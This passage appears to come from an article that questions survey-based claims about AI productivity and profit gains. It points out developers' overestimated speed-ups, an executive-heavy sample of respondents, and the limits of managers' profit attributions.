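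People may also misjudge their own gains. MIT Sloan describes a 2025 study of experienced software developers who believed AI had made them at least 20 percent faster, when it had made them take 19 percent longer. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19 percent is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason not to take the 80 percent at face value. The respondents aren't typical workers either. Of the roughly 1,490 who answered that question, 72 percent were executives or senior managers and only 13 percent had no managerial role. Weighting by GDP adjusts for the mix of countries but not for who chooses to answer the survey.

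Managers probably know whether their company uses AI, so the adoption figures deserve some trust. They are less likely to know what profits would have been without it. The flat 37 percent is still informative, because managers who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to credit it with some profit, and most of them didn't. It is little help in judging the size of the benefit, since a company that gets a thousandth of its profit from AI counts the same as one that gets a tenth. To test the $4.4 trillion estimate properly, researchers would need to compare companies' accounts before and after they adopted AI with those of similar companies that didn't.
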